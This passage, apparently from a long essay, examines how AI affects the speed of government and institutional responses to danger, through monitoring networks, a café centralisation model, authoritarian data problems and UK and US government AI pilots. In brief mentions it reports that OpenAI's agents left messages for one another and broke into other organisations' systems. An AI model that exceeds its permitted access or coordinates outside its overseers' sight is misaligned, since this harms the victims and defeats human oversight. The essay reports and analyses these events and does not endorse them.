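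A model may be unable to recognize some dangers, however long it monitors for them. If each of the five models has an even chance of recognizing a given danger, and those chances are independent, all five will miss one danger in 32. Adding a thousand watchers who use the same five models would not lower that rate.

The five models may not be independent of one another, even if they come from different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in a 2025 paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially alike, even when different companies had built them. These were test questions rather than security alerts, and the overlap could be smaller in monitoring, where watchers can add their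 own rules and context.

Hugging Face ran into a related shared failure. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The safeguards would probably have blocked any other victim relying on the same services. Hugging Face got round the problem by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

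Shared sources matter as much as shared models. During the Wuhan outbreak, HealthMap, ProMED and BlueDot all depended on news and posts that began to appear on December 30, many of them traceable to the same leaked notices. Without the leaks, all three would probably have issued no alert until the city made its announcement. Two firms that use the same model on their own private logs can still be fairly independent, because their evidence differs. The network's effective size therefore depends on how many separate bodies of evidence its members hold, as well as on how many different models they use.

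### False alarms

More monitoring also produces more false alerts, and when real dangers are rare, the false alerts far outnumber the real ones. Suppose the health ministry watches 1,000 hospitals and flags any that reports 20 or more pneumonia patients in a week. Chance alone will set off about 21 alerts a week, or 1,100 a year. If one real outbreak starts each year and the system always catches it, only about one alert in 1,100 is real. An official who dismissed every alert would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would miss every outbreak.

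This may partly explain OpenAI's decision of June 27. A test of hacking ability will set off alarms designed to detect hacking, so on-call staff had reason to think such an alarm was harmless. Kaspersky describes the same habit at Hugging Face, where defences blocked many of the intruder's attempts over several days and nobody followed up. Security software often logs blocked attempts as routine information.

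AI can help by ranking alerts more accurately. If a language model reading the patients' notes could rule out nine in ten of the chance alerts without discarding a real one, 110 chance alerts a year would remain, which an office could investigate. Waiting for confirmation takes fewer resources. If the ministry acts only when the same hospital exceeds the limit two weeks in a row, chance produces about 24 alerts a year, but every real outbreak gets an extra week to spread.

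Independent watchers can save time here that a single system cannot. Suppose a pharmacy chain tracks sales of cough medicine near each hospital and also raises a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the ministry acts when both are over the limit in the same week, chance again produces about 24 alerts a year, but without the week's delay. The gain disappears if both use the same model and it misreads a harmless flu season, because the second alarm then repeats the first one's mistake. A mild winter illness could fool both even if they used different models.

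### Data that only an authority can demand

The number of outside watchers hardly matters when the evidence never becomes public. In May, nobody outside OpenAI could see the messages its agents left for one another. An authority with a legal right to those records could have looked at them then, whereas METR and Redwood got access only after the damage, by invitation and for six days. METR wants independent investigators to have deep access to developers' data after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

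The power to demand data is less useful to people who cannot pick out what matters in it. OpenAI had every record it needed in May. Services Australia ran the Medicare portal and still heard about the break-in from the company whose agent had carried it out. An authority that collected the logs of every AI developer would gain many signals that no outsider has, but it would also receive every developer's false alarms, and one office would have to rank them all. If that office missed something, no outsider would have the records needed to catch the mistake.

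A law could instead give several bodies, such as a regulator, an outside auditor and a rival agency, access to the same private records. Because they would share the evidence, they would be less independent than watchers with separate sources, and each extra body would add to the risk of leaks. But each could rank the signals differently, and if an on-call team decided to let a test continue, others would also have seen the alert.

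## Getting local information to the centre

A legal right to records gives an authority only what somebody has recorded. Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argues that much of what a decision depends on is never recorded. In his account, the first to learn of a change are the people close to it, such as a foreman who sees a machine standing idle or a shipper who knows which vessels sail half empty. To pass this on to a planner, they would have to turn it into statistics. Statistics combine items that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. He accepted that this person knows little about the rest of the economy, but thought prices supplied the missing information.

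Warnings have the same difficulty. A nurse may notice that several patients with an odd cough work at the same market. This is local knowledge, meaning facts that people on the spot know but that are hard to write down and send to the centre. Her hospital's weekly report to the ministry may give only the number of patients with a cough.

Even if every nurse wrote everything down, nobody at the ministry could read it all. Hayek made this point too, and asked how society can use more resources than any one mind can control. AI may weaken both obstacles, because software can turn conversations, images and working habits into data and then read far more of it than a person could. The most careful argument that this favours the centre is *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig, an economist who held posts at Harvard and OpenAI when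 the paper came out.

### Headquarters and ten cafés

One example is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. Each café needs both its equipment and its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and neither is worth anything without the other. The parties first agree on who owns the equipment. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the proceeds according to what each could earn alone and what each adds to every possible partnership. A manager who owns the ovens could carry on without headquarters, so she gets a larger share of what her effort brings in and puts in more effort. The better ownership arrangement is the one that produces more total value.

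The result depends on four quantities:

- λ is the coordination gain. If λ is 1.5, an extra hour of effort yields 50% more when headquarters directs several cafés together than when each café runs separately.
- α is local autonomy, the share of that hour's yield that a manager could get without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.
- N is the number of cafés.
- K is headquarters' processing capacity, counted in cafés per round of decisions.

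If managers cannot hand over what they know, headquarters gains nothing by owning all the ovens, because an oven is useless without the knowledge that goes with it. The managers also lose their independent income and try less hard. Local ownership is therefore better no matter how large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion in the form of a theorem.

If the knowledge can move, central ownership is better whenever

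λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

An example with ten cafés shows where this comes from. Suppose a manager's extra hour yields 1 in partnership with headquarters when only her own café is involved. With ten managers, the rule for dividing the proceeds gives that partnership a weight of 9/22, or about 0.41, and gives what she could earn alone a weight of one half. If α is 0.2, each manager who owns her café has an incentive of 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.51, and the ten incentives add up to 5.1. Under central ownership she has no independent income, and her partnership with headquarters counts only if her café is among the K that headquarters can handle. Each of those K cafés contributes 0.41 × λ. If K is 2, the total is 0.82 × λ, which exceeds 5.1 only if λ is above 6.2. If K is 10, the total is 4.1 × λ, and a λ of just over 1.2 is enough. The comparison leaves out everyone's share of what the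 whole chain produces together, because that share is the same under both arrangements.

| Coordination gain λ above which central ownership is better (N = 10) | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| α = 0.2 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

AI writes down local knowledge, which moves the chain from the case where local ownership always wins to the case in the table. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to software that learns the working habits of skilled staff from transcripts of their conversations, and to Walmart, where head office may now know more from sales data about a customer's taste in ice cream than the shopkeeper does. AI also raises K, which moves the chain from left to right in the table. Models in 2025 could take in between several hundred and about two thousand pages at once, and search tools let them look up facts in much larger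 collections.

But the threshold depends mostly on the ratio of N to K, so greater capacity helps the centre only if the number of things to coordinate grows more slowly than that capacity. If AI doubles K from 2 to 4 but the number of cafés also doubles from 10 to 20, the threshold for an α of 0.2 stays at about 6.1. Similarly, a health ministry that could read five times as many reports would be no better off if hospitals sent five times as many.

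The paper backs the theory with cases from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, had a central computer system tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The paper also cites rising concentration. For example, the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is weaker evidence of centralisation, because a company can grow and still leave decisions to its local managers.

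### Knowledge can also travel outward

The economist Avi Goldfarb, who discussed the paper for the volume in which it appears, accepts that AI could centralize decisions but thinks the opposite is equally possible. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to express. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while many of the local decisions are already in the manual. If AI can write down what head office knows, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task. He also notes that online marketplaces already coordinate payments and deliveries for millions of sellers who still make their own business decisions.

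In the café model, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α. Suppose λ is 1.5 and headquarters can handle all ten cafés. At an α of 0.2, the threshold is 1.2, so central ownership is better. If AI tools in the cafés raise α to 0.8, the threshold rises to almost 2, and a λ of 1.5 no longer guarantees that central ownership is better. This reply works only if the tools reach local people soon enough, which Goldfarb expects because earlier computing technologies spread widely.

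Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could flow outward, but argue that the centre still has the advantage where units depend heavily on one another. In slides with the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) answer "Maybe" to the suggestion that AI empowers the periphery as much as the centre, and add that single AI agents have been outperforming complicated teams of agents. Those results come from agents working on a shared task, so they are more relevant to how one organization should set up its software than to whether several companies with different records and motives would notice more than one company would.

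In emergencies, organisations have both handled problems locally and passed information to the centre. Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 break-in, investigated it with an open-weight model on its own computers, work it might once have had to leave to a government agency or a specialist firm. Amazon's findings about Fable 5, which came from a few researchers, reached the White House in time for an order the next day.

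### From value to response time

The café model compares the value that two arrangements produce but doesn't account for time, so an arrangement that needs a month for each round of decisions does as well as one that needs an hour. K can still be converted into time. A ministry that can take in reports from two provinces a day needs five days to cover ten provinces. If AI raises its capacity to ten a day, it needs one day.

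The other steps also limit the gain from easier reporting. In the earlier example of a 30-day response, reports take 6 days to reach the centre. If software reads local records directly and cuts that step to zero, the response takes 24 days. If AI also makes analysis and drafting ten times faster, the response takes 15.9 days, 10 of which are spent noticing the problem.

Central ownership produces more value whenever λ is above the threshold, but it could also do so when λ is below it, for example if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'. So the table is not a list of cases in which networks do better.

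The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that managers can cooperate with headquarters but never directly with one another. All the gains from coordination therefore need a centre, whereas actors in a pluralist network cooperate without one. In the version with two cafés and unlimited capacity, central ownership is better when λ exceeds 1 + 3α. If the two managers could also join forces, and doing so multiplied the yield of their effort by the same λ, the same reasoning would give a threshold of (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). The threshold would rise from 1.6 to 1.75 when α is 0.2, from 2.5 to 4 when α is 0.5, and from 3.4 to 13 when α is 0.8. The assumption matters more when each member of a network can do more alone, though this calculation ignores the costs of links between independent actors.

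Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that local decisions may do better during turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, because reacting quickly to local information is especially valuable then. They associate this advantage with the transition to powerful AI and expect centralization to do better eventually. But a fast takeoff would itself be a turbulent transition, so the concession applies to the same period that the centralization case is about. They add that AI systems tend to fail in rare situations with little data. A new kind of danger is rare by definition, and the first people to encounter it may have only an odd detail that no database has a field for.

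Dangers from AI systems may be an exception, since a developer's computers record much of what happens. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI already had the records but lacked the capacity to see which ones mattered. AI that raises K would help with that, whether the company, a regulator or an outside auditor used it.

### What earlier technology did inside firms

In a 2014 paper, *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested how technology changes who makes decisions within companies. They assumed that people handle the problems they can solve and pass the rest up to a boss. Easier access to information should therefore give people more autonomy, because they can solve more problems themselves, while easier communication should reduce it, because asking the boss takes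 less effort.

Their data on American and European manufacturers fitted both predictions. Where plant managers had software that brought together data on orders, stock and production, head office left more decisions to them. Production workers with computer-aided design and manufacturing tools also had more freedom. Workers and plant managers had less autonomy where internal networks linked staff to their superiors. Companies that trust their plant managers might buy different software, so the economists also used differences that companies had not chosen, such as distance from where the planning software originated, and the results got stronger.

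AI can serve as information technology or communication technology. An assistant that helps a plant manager work out why a machine keeps failing is information technology. A system that reads the plant's sensors and sends headquarters a summary every hour is communication technology. The same model could do both, so buying AI does not settle who will make decisions in a company or government. The 2014 study is about who made decisions in factories before modern AI, and it did not measure how long those decisions took. But it gives a reason to doubt that easier information processing always favours the top.

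### Bad news on its way up

The café managers want the chain to do well, but officials under an authoritarian government may have good reasons to keep the centre ignorant, and then better tools for sending information up do not help. In Wuhan, the authorities kept cases out of the national reporting system. In early 2020 police also reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, and the city kept reporting no new cases while local political meetings were under way.

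Officials can delay a response just by understating a problem. Suppose reports pass through four levels of government on their way to the capital, and each level understates the number of cases by 10%. An outbreak of 100 cases is then reported to the capital as 66. If each level understates by 20%, it is reported as 41. If the capital acts once reported cases reach a fixed number, and cases double every five days, action is delayed by about 3 days in the first case and 6.4 days in the second. The larger delay is slightly longer than the whole reporting step in the 30-day example. Using AI to analyse the figures in the capital would not recover any of this lost time.

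*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a theory of why such distortions worsen over time. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he comes to value loyalty over competence in his advisers. Less competent advisers make mistakes more likely. Even a calculating ruler can end up in an "informational bubble", surrounded by people who cannot or will not correct him.

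AI could strengthen the bubble around a leader. Farrell and colleagues argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that a leader's ideology shapes what a government asks its software to look for and how officials interpret the results, so the results confirm his prejudices. Such a bias could persist even as new data arrives. Suppose two provinces have equally many corrupt officials, but 60% of past arrests came from one and 40% from the other. Software that assigns inspectors in proportion to past arrests would send 60 of 100 to the first province and 40 to the other. If each inspector finds one case, the new records show the same 60–40 split and appear to confirm the error.

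The same loop can occur in a democracy, and Farrell and colleagues discuss American policing as an example, but they argue that people in a democracy can protest, sue or publish a different count. Their example from China is Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, in which some officials met their targets by moving villagers into city apartments, where they fell back into poverty. Xi later acknowledged problems with the campaign, so he did learn of them, but only after the damage. Farrell has since played down the essay's claims. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023), he calls them "plausibility claims" and points to later work by the political scientist Eddie Yang as the real test.

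### Models trained on censored data

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang starts from the premise that people who fear punishment watch what they say. The more a government represses speech, the less its data reveal about what people think, and the worse any AI that learns from those data will perform. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

According to Farrell, Yang tested this on censorship software. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had used. The model's accuracy fell as repression rose, and fell most during political crises. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where they could speak freely, improved accuracy considerably.

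The finding about crises matters most for response time, because a crisis is when a government most needs to know what is going on. The software has already encountered most of what people say in calm periods, but in a crisis they start to say things they had kept to themselves, in words new to the software. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, gives the example of the protesters who held up blank sheets of paper against China's Covid-19 rules. He adds that human censors still make the final judgment on ambiguous posts flagged by software. Human judgment is slow, and ambiguous posts will be most numerous when protests are spreading.

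Foreign data may partly make up for the bias in domestic data. Law thinks posts from abroad are only partly useful, because people in China write in puns and coded phrases that foreign users do not need, and he cites studies in which such data did not make up for the bias. Farrell reads Yang's results more favourably. The two accounts are compatible if foreign posts improve a censorship model but leave it worse than one trained on honest domestic data.

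Yang's experiment does not show that AI will fail at every kind of reporting to the centre. Fear changes what people say about the government, but it has much less effect on electricity meter readings or the genetic sequence of a virus, provided that officials don't interfere with the equipment. An authoritarian government may therefore measure power consumption well but public anger poorly. Evidence about a dangerous AI model would come partly from computer logs, which are like meter readings, and partly from engineers, who would have to be willing to admit that something had gone wrong.

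Bad data can also affect the general-purpose models that officials use to analyse and summarize information. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that about 1.6% of the Chinese documents in a widely used open training dataset closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. After they further trained an open-weight model on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered political questions more favourably to China's government than before in almost 80% of comparisons.

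Commercial chatbots also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. Among 37 countries whose language few people speak elsewhere, chatbots answering in a country's own language were more favourable about its government where media control was tighter. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and they built the Chinese case study to examine the cause. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary by the same team, reports the same pattern across 38 countries in GPT-5.5, a much newer model.

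An official who asks such a model in Chinese how a policy is going might well get a rosier answer than the evidence supports. However, the experiments tested opinions about leaders and institutions, not whether a model would misread a table of hospital admissions. China's rules may add to the slant. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that developers there must in practice leave politically sensitive data out of training. A foreign newspaper or laboratory that consults the same models in Chinese will get the same slant, so a network of outside observers could be misled in the same way.

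Censorship can also slow the centre by delaying the information that reaches it. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, expects better AI to make censorship more efficient. If software had deleted the leaked Wuhan notices within minutes, local officials would have been spared embarrassment, and Beijing would probably have heard of the outbreak later. Farrell and colleagues mention a 2013 study suggesting that China left some complaints online because its leaders learned from them. A government that automates deletion has to decide whether to keep that source of information, perhaps by collecting posts before removing them. Even if it does, people who expect deletion or worse will post less.

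### Watching the officials

A ruler with AI could also try to force officials to tell the truth. Maria Nagawa, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they do or want. AI closes this gap by combining records that used to sit in separate systems, so leaders can now find and punish, on a large scale, officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa is worried about losing this safeguard, but the same tools could shorten a central authority's response time by making it dangerous for officials to hide bad news and harder for them to delay carrying out orders.

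Whether AI tools bring local information to the centre depends on what the ruler punishes. Suppose an official has bad news. Reporting it brings him 1 unit of blame, and hiding it brings him 5 if the centre finds out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding the news brings 0.5 units on average, so he hides it. If AI raises the chance to 60%, the average rises to 3 and he reports it. But if the same system also records which officials cause embarrassment, and the blame for reporting rises to 4, he will hide the news again, although the centre is now six times as likely to catch him. Surveillance for disloyalty, the kind Nagawa describes, seems likely to increase the expected blame for both reporting and hiding.

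Mistaken accusations weaken the incentive further. Suppose software screens a million officials, 1% of whom hide important news, and it catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 9,000 guilty officials and 49,500 innocent ones. If the government punishes everyone flagged, honesty offers much less protection than the ruler intended. If it investigates each case, it needs many investigators and a lot of time. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes rulers swinging between a low threshold for suspicion, which punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, and a high one, which misses real threats. The article gives China as its example.

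### Going round the officials

A government can collect information directly instead of monitoring the officials who report it. The best evidence comes from air pollution in China, though it involves automatic sensors rather than AI. Cities used to report their own pollution levels, but from about 2013 the central government installed monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, 2022) compared the reported figures just before and just after the switch in each city. Reported levels of one common pollutant rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution had not changed overnight, so cities had been reporting only about three-quarters of the true level.

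This large gain in accuracy supports the view that technology can free a central authority from depending on its own officials. The gain was incomplete because officials could still tamper with the sensors. In 2018 a court jailed the former environment chief of Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, after people acting for him had interfered with monitors more than a hundred times. Beijing discovered the interference, which it might not have done under the old system.

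AI could extend the method from pollution to anything that leaves a trace in documents, images or speech. Some Chinese local governments have begun to use language models on residents' complaints. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and district officials claimed that the share of complaints sent to the right department had risen from 70% to 95%. If misdirection delays a complaint by a week, that would cut the average delay from misdirection from 2.1 days to about 8 hours. These figures come from the officials who run the system and measure only sorting within one district, so they do not show whether the national government hears more of what residents complain about.

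Local officials find it harder to suppress a complaint that goes straight from a resident into a database than one made to them in person. Beijing's city government has run its telephone hotline on this principle since 2019, and ranks neighbourhoods by how many complaints they resolve and how satisfied the callers are. The ranking encourages local officials to fix problems quickly, but also to press callers for good ratings, which is another form of the misreporting that the hotline was meant to avoid.

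Evidence on surveillance is firmer. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of unrest since the early 2010s. Local governments bought more of the technology after protests, and the purchases reduced later protests. The central authority evidently gained control, but it may also have lost information, because the capital learns from protests about problems that local officials have not reported.

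## Analysis, drafting and paperwork

Once information reaches a central authority, its staff must analyse it and write something that a minister or agency head can approve. These steps took 9 of the 30 days in the earlier example, which assumed that AI could make them ten times faster. Several governments have given their officials AI tools, and the time savings they report vary greatly by task.

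### Office assistants in Whitehall

The largest trial ran in Britain from the end of September through December 2024. Twelve government bodies gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts, searches and summarizes inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day.

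The time-saving figure comes from a survey, and nobody timed the work itself. The 7,115 respondents each picked a range for their daily saving, and analysts took the middle of each range. There was no comparison group. Respondents were also keener on the tool than the average licence holder. Only 2% of them had not used it at all, while in any given month about a fifth of licence holders did not use it. In a 2025 statement to the UK Parliament, a minister nevertheless called the findings "eye-opening" and the methodology robust.

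The Department for Business and Trade studied its own 1,000 Copilot licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Users kept a diary for a week and estimated how long each task would have taken without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from volunteers. Analysts counted time as lost when people produced something they never used or did a task only because they had the tool. After that correction, drafting a document with Copilot saved 1.3 hours and writing an email saved 0.2 hours, while arranging meetings took 0.6 hours longer.

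The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six of them with Copilot. Copilot users summarized reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others, and did so more accurately. Both groups took about the same time on emails. Spreadsheet analysis took longer with Copilot and the results were worse. Copilot users made slides 8 minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. With groups this small, one slow reader could explain much of the half-hour gap in summarizing.

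The department found no robust evidence that the saved time made staff more productive, though it had not planned to collect much evidence on this. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. Some users said they spent the time on strategic work, others on training or a lunchtime walk. Legal and policy staff, whose work is closest to decisions, found Copilot less suitable for their work than communications and human resources staff did. Policy teams in the wider trial had trouble using it with documents that contained conflicting opinions.

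Neither study followed a decision from beginning to end, so neither can show that decisions came sooner. The software dates from late 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so officials may well save more time on documents now. But if a proposal waits a week for a minister to read it, a better draft doesn't shorten that wait.

### Sorting replies to a consultation

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. Its AI unit built a tool called Consult to sort the replies. The tool proposes a list of recurring themes, which officials can edit. A language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes, and officials check the result.

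Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested an AI tool that assigns themes to consultation replies. They used it on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers checked the tool's themes and left them unchanged for 60% of replies. The tool had an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and both missed and wrongly added themes lower the score. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so the tool did nearly as well as a second person would. But the Scottish reviewers saw the tool's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

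Checking a reply took a median of 23 seconds. Agreeing the list of themes was slower, and reviewers found it demanding.

The consultation closed on February 14, 2025, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024). The evaluation is dated March 20, so officials had checked the replies within five weeks. Ministers announced a bill on May 6, before they had published their response to the consultation. A UK government press release, published later with the evaluation, said the Scottish response would follow by the end of June. It is hard to say whether faster sorting of the replies brought the announcement forward.

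In 2025 an independent commission reviewed the water industry, and the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240. The UK government says in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that this helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales.

The commission's call for evidence ran from February 27 to April 23, according to *Independent Commission on the Water Sector Regulatory System* (2025), a notice from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, which replied to the call. The final report came out on July 21, 89 days after the call closed, and ministers announced the same day that they would abolish Ofwat. If a reader needs three minutes for each reply, sorting 50,000 by hand would take 2,500 hours, or more than six weeks for ten people. The tool could therefore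 have saved a good part of those 89 days, but the commission could have hired more readers, and nobody knows how long the work would have taken without AI. Ofwat did not close that day, because abolishing it takes an act of Parliament.

The reporter Elizabeth Greenberg writes that experts spent 22 hours checking the tool's results. If that is the total, it allows 1.6 seconds per reply, so they can have checked only a sample. The tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These rates don't show that the tool outdid the experts, because it had two chances to match and each group had only one. The government's figure of 75,000 working days saved a year is a projection.

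### Writing rules and repealing them

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini models. Officials told staff that Gemini could produce a draft rule in about 20 minutes and that the department should go from an idea to a complete draft within 30 days. Above the Law's *Trump Admin Plans To Let AI Write Transportation Regulations* (2026) covered the story with some alarm about aircraft safety. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, staff fear that their only job will be "to proofread this machine product".

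The 30-day figure is a promise, and it covers only the time until the draft is ready. The White House then reviews the draft, the public gets several weeks to comment, and the agency has to answer the significant comments.

DOGE, the office President Trump set up to shrink the government, went further. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes its 2025 proposal to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. The Washington Post, which obtained the plan that July, reported a target of about 100,000 rules by January 2026. According to the plan, the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. These "decisions" were recommendations to delete, and repealing a rule normally takes the same public procedure as making one. The deadline passed with far fewer repeals than planned.

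Faster drafting may also cause delays later, because courts strike down rules they find arbitrary. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns that language models invent facts, agree too readily with users and can lose track of long records. As with the failed responses in the earlier arithmetic, faster drafting saves no time overall if courts send enough rules back to the start. Skerry (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking.

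In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a new office to run an AI system that would help write laws and suggest changes to existing ones by comparing them with court rulings and data on public services. The Financial Times reported that the government expected to make lawmaking 70% faster.

That number was a forecast, but a faster draft probably matters more there than in Washington, because the country's rulers legislate by decree and its parliament only advises. Suppose drafting a law takes 60 days in both countries, and approvals then take 40 days in one and 340 in the other. Cutting drafting time by 70% would save 42 days in each, so the first country would pass its law in 58 days instead of 100, and the second in 358 instead of 400.

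| Case | What got faster | Basis for the figure | Did a decision come sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 12 UK bodies | Office tasks, by 26 minutes a day | Users' estimates | Not studied |
| Copilot, Department for Business and Trade | Drafting, by 1.3 hours a document | Users' estimates, plus 11 people timed | Not studied |
| Consult, Scotland | Checking, at 23 seconds a reply | Measured | Unclear |
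| Consult, water review | Sorting, down to two hours | Reported by the government | Plausibly, by some weeks |
| US Transportation Department | Draft rules within 30 days | Promised | No evidence yet |
| DOGE | Half of all rules repealed | Promised | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Lawmaking, by 70% | Promised | No evidence yet |

AI may do more for routine cases, where the paperwork is most of the decision, than for decisions about new dangers, which are seldom routine. In FedScoop's *AI can help government work better*, Paul Decker, who runs the research firm Mathematica, cites officials in King County, Washington. They estimate that AI has cut the time needed to black out personal details in a property-tax application from 30 minutes to under five seconds. This is only one task within the application, but a clerk with a thousand applications waiting would reach the last one about 500 hours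 sooner.

### Better decisions or better-looking reasons

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *AGI's Bureaucratic Future* that government bureaucracy will survive powerful AI and may even grow. He sees bureaucracy as the way a society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers at scale, and thinks AI could improve all four. He also hopes AI will make agencies "scrutable", so that outsiders can follow their reasoning and challenge it.

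Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that Caputo describes what agencies can do but not what their officials want. In Broughel's account, the procedures the public sees are largely formalities, and officials mostly decide elsewhere. If so, an agency that has already chosen its rule will use AI to write a longer and more polished justification for it. A post on Notice & Comment imagines such a case, in which the US housing department sends unusually detailed replies to commenters on a rule, although nobody there has read even the best comments in full.

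In a note printed with Broughel's article, Caputo concedes that agencies need incentives to use AI well and that providing them will probably take legal reform. But he expects Congress, courts and the public to use AI to examine agencies' decisions directly, which could supply the missing incentives.

Much depends on whether the reasons an agency publishes are the ones it acted on. Broughel's own evidence on this is mixed. He cites a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which almost all of 52 program offices said that public comments had led to at least some substantive change in their rules. The offices had a motive to say this about their own conduct, but some of them must have been open to persuasion.

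This dispute about quality also affects how much time AI saves. If officials decide first and justify afterwards, AI that writes the justification in a day instead of months lets them act months sooner, so Broughel's pessimism about quality supports the view that AI speeds up central authorities. If Caputo is right that agencies do some of their reasoning on paper, then drafting is partly how officials discover that a plan won't work. Skipping it saves less time than it seems to, because someone will discover the flaw after the rule takes effect.

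### Why the bureaucracy stays

DOGE's plans drew on the idea that AI could take over much of what officials do. Henry Farrell, the political scientist who worked on *Spirals of Delusion*, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi examine that idea in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They think it is a mistake to regard large models as agents with motives of their own. They argue that a language model connects its user with the many people who wrote its training text, and so resembles a market or a bureaucracy, which also arrange relations among people. They call all three "social technologies". One of these may change how another works, but on their account AGI gives no reason to expect a bureaucracy without people.

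In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post on his blog Programmable Mutter, Farrell argues that someone who believes a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's programme, and that AGI is close, will easily conclude that AGI is the way to carry it out. But officials also settle disputes between departments and answer to courts and legislatures, and faster drafting does not resolve a disagreement between, say, the transport and environment ministries.

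The argument's comparison to a market or a library is hard to reconcile with the behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which left messages for one another and broke into another company. AI agents may come to do far more of an office's work than Farrell and Shalizi expect. Even so, somebody has to decide which agent may commit the ministry to what, and whose objection can stop it, and bureaucratic rules exist to answer those questions.

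### The same tools in outsiders' hands

Members of the public, companies and campaign groups can use the same software to write to the government. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect AGI to upset the balance between states and their citizens. They warn that a state could become strong enough to control everyone, or could lose its authority to private actors with their own AI. Floods of paperwork are an early, mundane form of that loss of authority.

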